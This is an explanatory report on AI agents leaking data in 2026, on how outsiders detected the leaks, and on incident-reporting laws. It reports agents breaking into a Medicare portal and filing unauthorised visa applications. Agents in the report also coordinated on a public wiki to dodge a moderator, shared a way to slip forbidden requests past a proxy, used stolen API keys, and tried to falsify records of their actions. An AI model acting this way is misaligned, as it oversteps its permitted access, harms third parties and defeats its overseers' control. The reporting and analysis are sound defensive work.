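OpenAI's email said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back "a small test file". The company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access.

The public accounts in September were less clear. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* said the agent had accessed public and non-public files. Albanese called the incident a "hack" and said the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this and that a forensic investigation was still under way. OpenAI had publicly mentioned only aggregate health statistics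 and internal file names.

The email, which ABC News later obtained, resolves part of this dispute. It shows that OpenAI privately told the agency that its agent had written a file, two weeks before the prime minister's announcement. It is still unclear whether the agent wrote more than one small test file. OpenAI's transcript and the server's own records could together provide a reliable answer. The transcript should show the agent's commands and the server's replies, and the server's records should show which files were created or changed.

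The agent made the server run commands, which is a serious intrusion whatever the server stores. It also read files and settings that were not meant for the public. Because the server sent their contents back to the agent, this was also exfiltration, although the material had little obvious value. Novaknown considers the facts narrower than the rhetoric, since the portal exists to publish statistics, and that is fair as a description of the harm.

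Both sides said they had no evidence of access to personal records. OpenAI's finding is fairly good evidence that no such access occurred, because a complete transcript would include whatever the server returned to the model.

#### How each side accounts for the delay

The public announcement came 97 days after the intrusion. OpenAI was unaware of the incident for up to 54 of those days. The size of its review partly explains that delay, but not the next 29 days, when OpenAI had documented the incident but had not told Services Australia. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had done, but an earlier warning would have let the agency fix the flaw sooner.

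In a statement about a different incident, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears during training and testing. That is true, but a developer doesn't need an industry standard to tell an agency that its server has a flaw outsiders can exploit. The company apologised, and SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI's chief strategy officer would appear before a parliamentary committee the following month.

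The government was responsible for the remaining 14 days. In the tabled documents, Services Australia attributes the first few to its daily inbox check and the need to confirm that the flaw was real. These are ordinary reasons, since an agency has to check tips from the public. Passing the news on was slower, and other officials heard of the flaw four days after staff had confirmed it. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

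No breach-notification deadline seems to have applied to any of this, because aggregate statistics and program files are not personal information.

### How long each case took

The dates below come from the companies' own accounts, the tabled documents and press reports. The Hugging Face intrusion is included for comparison, although the victim discovered it without a look-back review.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Victim told | Public told |
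|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 test | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three other Claude tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one organisation had not been reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |
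| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 13 July by Hugging Face; 20 July by OpenAI | Already knew | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute test (OpenAI's models) | From 25 July | 28 July | No date in OpenAI's account | 4 August |
| Irregular test (OpenAI's model) | No date in OpenAI's account | By 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |

Where both dates are available, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic took up to three months to discover its first three incidents, then three days to send the notices. Even in the Medicare case, OpenAI took longer to find the run than the 29 days it then waited to disclose it. The institute's network traffic monitoring was far faster than any look-back review, but the test it monitored had only just begun.

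### What look-back reviews cannot see

A search can only find leaks in transcripts the developer has kept. If the developer deletes its transcripts early, a finding of no leaks looks the same as one based on complete records, unless the developer also reports which transcripts are missing.

Even when transcripts survive, suspicious exchanges can be harder to find later if they weren't flagged at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both safety filters and the logging of suspicious exchanges on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. A later search for existing warnings would have found none from those platforms, so anyone looking for the dangerous exchanges would have had to search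 the raw transcripts.

Transcripts are also unavailable for much of the work that agents do for customers. If a provider has agreed to store nothing and the customer keeps no transcripts, nobody can review what the agents did. Developers also don't receive transcripts when a customer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, so a company with something to hide could choose such a model for that reason.

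Where providers hold customers' transcripts, searching them all would raise a serious privacy problem, because a false alarm could lead the provider's staff to read a customer's legal advice or trade secrets. Providers could reduce this risk by having software do the first two stages of the search and asking the customer to examine any transcripts that remain. The customer would also know better than the provider whether an agent had permission to send a particular file.

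Finding the most ordinary leaks requires knowing who was supposed to receive the data. Anthropic's wider search looked for signs of internet access and then for conduct like the four known break-ins. A search like that would have missed the transcript in which the agent at Harrow Tools, the invented wholesaler, emailed the customer list to the wrong Jon Marsh. Most people reading the transcript would have missed the leak too, unless they knew which Marsh worked at the mailing house.

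## Leaks found by outsiders

On 4 September 2026, independent researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that AI agents had used DSEWiki, a dormant German-language programming wiki, as a message board. They had found roughly 18,000 posts, most of them on that wiki, according to The Rundown's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions*. The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI's agents, although they had no access to OpenAI's transcripts.

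### How the researchers searched

After the attack on Hugging Face, researchers searched the public internet for other traces of AI agents. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes their description of the method.

A browser normally sends a GET request to read a page and a POST request to submit something. A developer can try to give an agent read-only access to the web by blocking most POST requests. But some old software accepts changes through GET requests, so the agent may still be able to write. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which software has this weakness. Its answer included early wikis, and a follow-up question produced the name UseModWiki, which DSEWiki apparently runs on.

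This let the researchers search a short list of places instead of the whole web. The method works only for agents that write to public pages through this loophole, so it would not find one that emailed a file to the wrong person.

### What the wiki's log showed

Wikis keep a public history of edits, and Willison summarises the timeline. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. By 19 June, agents had worked out that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names starting "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

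The moderator had seen the agents' posts three months before the researchers' report, but had no particular reason to connect them with an AI lab.

Wikis usually record the network address behind each edit too. An address can be traced to whoever registered it, often a cloud company that rents servers to many customers, and only that company knows which customer was using it. One post indicated that the agents' web traffic went through a proxy, a server that relays requests. If all the agents shared the proxy, the wiki would have recorded the proxy's address for each of them, so no one could count the agents by their addresses.

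The same post included instructions for other agents on how to get a forbidden request past the proxy by disguising it as a request to Microsoft's storage service. The post was itself a small leak, because it publicly revealed details of the developer's internal network.

| Question | What outsiders observed | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | 3,700 different names that agents gave themselves | Thousands of agents, although one agent can use several names |
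| What were they doing? | Messages exchanging answers, links and ways around restrictions | A timed web research task, which could have been for training or for evaluation |
| Who ran them? | Posts describing the agents' proxy and its restrictions | OpenAI, which later acknowledged the wiki incident |
| Why did the edits stop on 22 June? | A gap in the log | OpenAI had shut the agents down |

The count of names comes from TagTeam's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, which also reports that the researchers acknowledged they did not fully understand what the agents had done. Much of what the agents did outside the wiki would appear only in their transcripts.

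### When OpenAI learned of the wiki

Willison presumes that the edits stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down, which would mean that somebody there had noticed a problem by then. This is plausible, but the end of the edits is weak evidence for it. The task might have finished, and the agents returned in July and posted on a different topic, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate and complete shutdown.

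Reuters, which Willison quotes, had better evidence from inside the company. Two people familiar with the matter told it that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the September report and had kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. Both accounts could be true, because an engineer could have stopped a misbehaving run in June without anyone recognising a security incident. OpenAI's responders similarly found the agents' other message board that month without understanding its significance. OpenAI's alerts and internal messages would show when it learned of the incident, but outsiders don't have access to them.

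Four people also told Reuters that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison calls this denial narrow, and it does not cover resistance from anyone outside the legal team.

He also thinks a cover-up would make no sense when the evidence was on public websites. But the posts had been public since May and no one outside OpenAI had identified their source, so the company might have considered exposure unlikely.

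OpenAI did not directly answer when asked whether it was contacting the owners of affected sites. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DSEWiki and five other affected wikis, said the company had not contacted him, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

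### What volunteers found next

Within hours of the report, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search other sites for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which soon found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Axios notes that most of these finds were only a handful of posts, that many lacked independent confirmation, and that nobody had linked most of the sites to a particular company.

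Software developer Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had searched the web for exposed API keys, which let one program use another's service, and had used them to query an FBI crime-statistics site. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that one of the keys had been left on an obscure GitHub code-sharing page. The FBI site exists to publish statistics, and the researchers said the agents had got around its restrictions on bots but had not hacked a private database.

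Part of the evidence came from a public page of traffic statistics at Vanderbilt University, which showed that agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times. Through these requests, the agents had written their FBI queries and one person's API key into a log that anyone could read. The key had already leaked once before. If the FBI site logs requests by key, its records would also point to the key's owner, who had nothing to do with the agents.

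Other finds included nearly 30 edits made between May and July to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving Iowa cancer statistics. Von Arx told Reuters that her group had credible evidence of agents on 23 previously unreported sites, but added, "We have no idea how much is out there."

OpenAI could help to answer that by publishing the sites its own search found. Suppose it listed 30 sites, including 10 of the researchers' 23. OpenAI's search would then have found 43 per cent of the researchers' sites. If it had found the same share of all affected sites, the total would be about 69. The true number would probably be higher, because both searches are more likely to find sites with thousands of posts, which increases the overlap and so lowers the estimate.

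### Screenshots in public repositories

Researchers can also start from leaked material. In September, a study by Glow found 13,000 screenshots that coding agents had left in public code repositories. Corvin reports that the 343 companies affected included members of the Fortune 500. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the leak "PixelLeak".

The average of about 38 screenshots per company suggests that many of the leaks came from a working habit. A coding agent that changes a web page may take a screenshot to show that the change works, and the screenshot captures any data on the screen.

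A screenshot of a company's product often identifies the company but is weaker evidence of who published the screenshot. A repository's history normally names the account that added each file, but an employee and an agent may use the same account. Some coding agents mark their changes with their own name, which helps distinguish the two, though a person can add or remove that mark.

A company that finds its screenshots in a public repository should save the repository's history before cleaning up. Deleting an image from the current version usually leaves it available in older ones. Removing it from those too requires rewriting the history, which can destroy the record of when the leak began. The company may never learn who downloaded the images, because GitHub shows repository owners only 14 days of visitor and download counts.

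### How a canary token works

A canary token is a fake credential, link or file that alerts its owner when someone uses it, even if the owner has no access to the system that leaked it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a case from August and September that shows each step.

1. The owner plants the token and records where. hrbrmstr put fake keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in files on decoy servers.
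2. The owner waits. The keys open nothing of value and no honest program needs them, so almost any use is suspicious.
3. Someone tries a key, and a monitoring service sends an alert. On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys, and somebody tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds.
4. The owner traces the key back to the place where they planted it, then checks that server's log to see which address took it and what else the visitor did.

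Over six days, six machines rented from Google's cloud took 53 keys. In the last run, a machine that had never visited the decoys tried to use a stolen key, so the machine that uses a key can have a different address from the one that stole it. Neither address identifies the person responsible, though Google could presumably check who had rented the machines.

Harrow Tools, the invented wholesaler, could have put a canary in its customer list by adding a fictitious customer with an email address used nowhere else. If Jon Marsh's employer had then sent a sales offer to everyone on the list, Harrow would have received it at that address. But if the mailing house held an earlier copy with the same fictitious customer, Harrow could not have told which company had used the list, so each copy needs a different canary.

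### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Anything an agent reads, including passwords and keys, can leak from its model provider even if the agent has done nothing wrong. To find out how often this happens, HD Moore and his team at the security company Dragos planted canary tokens in about two million prompts to AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three provider breaches, stolen prompts and privacy settings that had been ignored.

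The team sent the prompts between July and November 2026. The secrets included AWS keys tied to an empty account, passwords, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each secret went into only one prompt to one provider, and that Moore controlled the systems that would register any attempt to use it. Moore could therefore trace an alert to the exact prompt that had leaked.

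*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that at least three providers had intruders in their systems, the earliest intrusion dating from mid-July, and that none of them knew until Dragos told them. At one provider, intruders took every prompt the study's team had sent during several short periods, and somebody tested some of the keys within hours, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a detailed summary of the study in Chinese.

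Some of the prompts stolen from the other two providers were sent with zero data retention requested, meaning the provider should not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. That setting offers little protection against an intruder who can copy prompts during processing.

Other leaks involved no break-in. On a marketplace where the cheapest seller handles each request, sellers could keep customers' prompts by switching on logging. The sellers Moore's team traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the team's test servers. The team also found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems had extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

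#### How the companies responded

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many model providers. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published three days after the study, reports that the company had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the connections through which providers offer their models. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so 125 is not a count of proven violations.

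OpenRouter links to public notices from three providers, Novita, Phala and Together, and notes that other affected providers have not published one. It did not name the three providers it had removed. A customer who used a provider directly might therefore not hear of a breach at that provider.

On 24 November the Chinese AI developer MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in a log and automatically visited some of them. Some of those requests were labelled zero-retention. MiniMax found no prompts or responses disclosed to third parties beyond those visits in the requests it checked.

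This explanation is credible because security software often opens links to check them. For the same reason, a visit to a planted web address is weaker evidence of theft than an attempt to use a planted key. MiniMax has since turned the system off on the affected routes and deleted the addresses from its log, so outside investigators can no longer use them to check its account of what happened.

#### What an alert proves

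A request sent through an aggregator such as OpenRouter often passes through several companies before it reaches the model, and each of them can read the whole prompt. An alert from a planted key shows which prompt leaked and which service Moore's team had sent it to, but any company along the route could have leaked it. OpenRouter is now checking network routes for providers that forward requests to third parties.

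Researchers can narrow down the source of a leak by sending different keys to the same provider through different routes. If the keys sent through a reseller trigger alerts and those sent directly do not, the reseller is the more likely source. The comparison works only if the researchers send enough keys through both routes over the same period.

Dragos did not name the three breached providers, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with those companies' records. The providers learned of their breaches from Dragos, which is good support for the study's main result. The study is weaker evidence of how common such breaches are, because Moore's team chose which services to test. It also cannot show how many real customers' prompts the intruders took.

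#### Why silence proves little

If no alert arrives, the secret may be safe, or a thief may have copied it without trying to use it. A careful thief may also recognise a canary, because an AWS key's identifier reveals its account, and some accounts are known to belong to canary services.

Suppose a provider leaks 1 per cent of its prompts, and thieves try one in ten of the keys they steal. Each prompt containing a planted key then has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing an alert. A customer who planted 100 such prompts would get no alert about 90 per cent of the time, and one who planted 1,000 would get none 37 per cent of the time. Planting about 3,000 would reduce the chance of getting no alert to 5 per cent.

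That calculation assumes a steady leak. If an intruder copies everything for a few hours and then leaves, 3,000 prompts sent the next day will reveal nothing. Spreading the prompts over several months gives a better chance of catching a short breach.

### Transcripts from an attacker's server

Outsiders sometimes obtain the transcripts. In June 2026, researchers at OpenAnalysis reported recovering more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server an attacker had been using. The sessions came from Claude and from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and documented break-ins at at least 14 companies, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*.

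The agent software stored its session histories on the computer where it ran. The attacker copied whole installations, including these histories, between servers they did not fully control. Investigators could therefore read the attacker's requests, the agents' tool calls and the files the agents produced. A victim with only its own server logs would have seen a single intrusion, with little to connect it to the others.

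Claude had done most of the attacker's work, including searching for credentials, databases and invoices. It had also written a report on individual victims that described how the attacker got in, what data was there and sometimes what the data might be worth. Investigators can use these reports as a list of possible losses, but each victim still needs to check them against the tool results and its own logs.

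The attacker had repeatedly told the agents that the break-ins were authorised security tests. An investigator who read only one session might have believed this too. Codex refused some requests, such as scanning live targets without authorisation, so a request in a transcript does not prove that the agent carried it out. VPNCentral adds that the logs contained résumés and job applications, which are useful leads to the attacker's identity, but criminals also use other people's documents.

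An earlier case began similarly, when the firm Gambit Security recovered a large collection of an attacker's materials in February 2026. The materials showed that the attacker had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations. ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) places the campaign between December 2025 and February 2026.

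Such finds depend on the attacker being careless. An attacker who deleted the session histories or ran the agents only on well-protected machines would leave nothing comparable for outsiders to recover.

### Private channels and mistaken identity

Most of what outsiders found in 2026 was on public pages or on a server that somebody had handed over. Data that an agent sends by email, in a private message or to a password-protected storage account leaves no public trace. The Australian government, for example, learned of the Medicare portal intrusion only from OpenAI's email. The known cases therefore overrepresent agents that wrote to public pages, and cannot be used to estimate how many used private channels.

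Canary tokens can detect leaks in some private channels, but only if someone planted them beforehand in the data that leaked. They also work poorly for information that a recipient can exploit without contacting anyone or logging in to anything, such as a price list that reaches a competitor.

Outsiders can also blame the wrong company. The program that stole hrbrmstr's keys used between 43 and 473 false identities in each run, including the names of web crawlers belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A website owner who trusted those names could have wrongly accused the three companies of the theft.

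The volunteers' search for familiar names and phrases carries a similar risk, because anyone could imitate the agents once the researchers had published their data. Posts from before 4 September are safer evidence, if the website's dates are reliable. Even a genuine agent's post may not show whether the agent acted on its own or a person told it what to write.

Before naming a developer, researchers can ask it to search its transcripts for the exact text of a post. A match would be strong evidence that the post came from one of its agents. If the developer finds none, the post may have come from someone else's agent, or the developer may already have deleted the transcript.

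## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

When an agent leaks data through a private channel, often only its developer can find out. Breach-notification laws mostly cover only personal data, and they rarely require a developer to tell a victim it has no relationship with. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares newer AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act contains similar duties. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for disasters, and most data leaks fall far below their reporting thresholds.

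### California's four kinds of incident

California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or exfiltrates them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
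2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

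The statute mentions exfiltration only in the first category, and only of the model's own weights. Under that category, a developer would not have to report the theft of all of a leading model's weights unless somebody was hurt. The harm requirement came late in the process, when amendments limited some categories to actual harm and cut the maximum penalty, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

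The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to notify the organisation harmed by its model.

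### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendments brought it into line with California's law. Both laws cover the same four kinds of incident, as does Illinois's SB 315.

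New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours. According to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk, the period starts when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred. This is slightly earlier than California's starting point, discovery, if "discovery" means certainty. Neither period begins before someone reads the transcript that reveals the incident. The law firm Davis Polk notes that, unlike California's law, New York's Act has no whistleblower protections and lets the Department of Financial Services, which receives the reports, write detailed rules. Those rules could require follow-up reports, according to PolicyRisk. Follow-up reports would help investigators more than the shorter deadline, since a developer rarely understands an incident after three days.

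### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The provider must report a "serious incident" to the authority of the member state where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
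- serious harm to property or the environment
- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

The fundamental-rights category is the most likely to cover a data leak. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak of personal data could qualify even if no one is injured. But the 2026 amendment postponed Article 73 along with other duties for high-risk AI systems.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and it already applies. Their providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance, turns this into fixed deadlines:

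| Type of incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not know this until the weekend of 18 July at the earliest, so the time it took to recognise its own agents would not have counted towards the deadlines. Meta declined to sign the code, so the vaguer wording of Article 55 applies to it instead.

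The main terms compare as follows:

| Law | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
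| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority | No routine publication | Set by each member state | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No routine publication | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

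The American penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Three leaks tested against the laws

An agent at Harrow Tools, the invented wholesaler, emailed a customer list to the wrong person. Harrow's duties would come entirely from personal-data law. No state AI law would require a report, because nobody was injured and the agent did not deceive its developer. Article 73 would not apply either, because an agent that searches files and sends email is not a high-risk system. Article 55 binds the company that made the model, and that company would probably never hear of the email.

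OpenAI's agents copied private code from Hugging Face during a test. Only the deception category in the state laws could apply. In Europe, the code of practice lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI probably had to report the incident there. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so the company would have struggled to apply the exemption to the whole incident.

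Another OpenAI agent read non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. It broke into a server, but there is no evidence that it deceived OpenAI, and the damage was slight. The state laws would not cover this incident. Even if the server had been in the EU, OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion caused no serious harm.

| Law or guidance | Misdirected customer list | Another company's private code | Unpublished government files |
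|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and Illinois SB 315 | No | Arguable | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 and its code | Very unlikely | Probably, for the model on sale | Doubtful |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 (voluntary) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The two American measures in the last rows cover more incidents because they apply when an agent gets past a control, even without physical harm.

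### Whether California's law covered the Hugging Face intrusion

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, analyzed the deception category in July. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, although public reports at the time did not show that the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on set tasks and had not planned for an attack on a real company. They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to prove, because the intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries. Overall, they judged that the law "arguably" did not require a report.

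Other outlets were more definite. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's report that the incident fell outside the rules.

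Evidence published after July strengthens the case for a report. The investigation by METR and Redwood found that some agents had tried to falsify records of their actions, which is much closer to deceiving the developer than breaking out of a sandbox is. The agents had also carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI called the incident a potential loss-of-control "warning shot". That description makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the incident did not demonstrate increased risk. It is still unclear whether the risk rose enough, because the statute requires a link to harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

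A report would have added little in this case because OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July already contained more than the four items California requires. But when only the developer knows about an incident, it can resolve all these doubts in its own favour, and nobody else can dispute it.

Arnold and Llerena have a related objection to the structure of the test. Officials need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but the law requires one only if the developer has already concluded that it was.

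### How regulators responded

The public cannot find out whether any developer reported an incident under SB 53 in 2026, because the reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state can share them with legislators and the governor, but may remove trade secrets first. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to a State of California listing, and will combine and anonymise the incidents. Four developers' models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, but the summary could list no incidents for that year if developers decided that none of theirs qualified.

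State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but thought there was more work to do. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the narrower outcome a mistake. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Whether there had been deception would not have mattered under that rule, though developers could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

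California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the intrusion, according to the San Francisco outlet Mission Local. Even if no report was required, he may have other grounds to act. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. But Not For Private Gain points out that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 largely covers models deployed externally, while the intrusion came mostly from a research model. Bonta also negotiated commitments on safety decisions when OpenAI restructured in 2025, and these do not depend on whether the intrusion meets the definition of an incident.

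Members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI, "to little avail," according to Mission Local. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but that statement does not include what OpenAI told them.

### Federal guidance on control incidents

As of September 2026, no federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The White House became more directly involved in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

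*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

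The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no outsider is affected. Developers can also share near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become control incidents. Under the guidance, developers should also preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause before restarting. These steps are far more useful for establishing that data leaked than California's four items.

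The definition excludes events caused mainly by an adversary, such as prompt injections. This distinction makes sense for studying why models misbehave, but investigators often cannot tell an attack from a mistake until late in the investigation, because both can produce the same tool calls.

The guidance could become binding through California law. SB 53 lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose the federal standard would then violate state law if it failed to meet that standard. Until that happens, no reporting statute makes the "must" in the White House's statement binding.

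### Bills in Congress and Australia's plans for 2027

The AI Incident Reporting Act would go furthest. It was introduced on 25 June, before the summer's disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would have seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). Reportable events would include a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access, get around controls or resist shutdown. The department would have to inform Congress of the most dangerous cases within 48 hours of receiving the report, and could impose fines of up to $2 million.

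The FRONTIER Act, which RadarFirst attributes to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combines serious-incident reporting with transparency rules and independent evaluation. It would also override state laws on those subjects, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This would improve reporting if the federal definition of a serious incident were broad enough to cover leaks that the state laws miss. If the definition were narrow, the Act would prevent states from fixing their own laws.

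*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements. None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September, and any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

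Australia's government responded to the Medicare intrusion with a taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reports that the incident strengthened the case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. A law modelled on California's would not have covered the Medicare intrusion. To shorten delays like the 29 days OpenAI waited after documenting the intrusion, Australia would need a law that is triggered by unauthorised access and requires notifying the system's owner as well as a regulator.

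### The case for compulsory reports

Arnold and Llerena argue that developers know far more than governments about their models' risks and have reasons not to share what they know. They predict that "most incidents will go unreported" under existing law. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone is harmed, including for unreleased models. They would also give agencies the power to investigate, because officials often cannot know in advance which details they will need.

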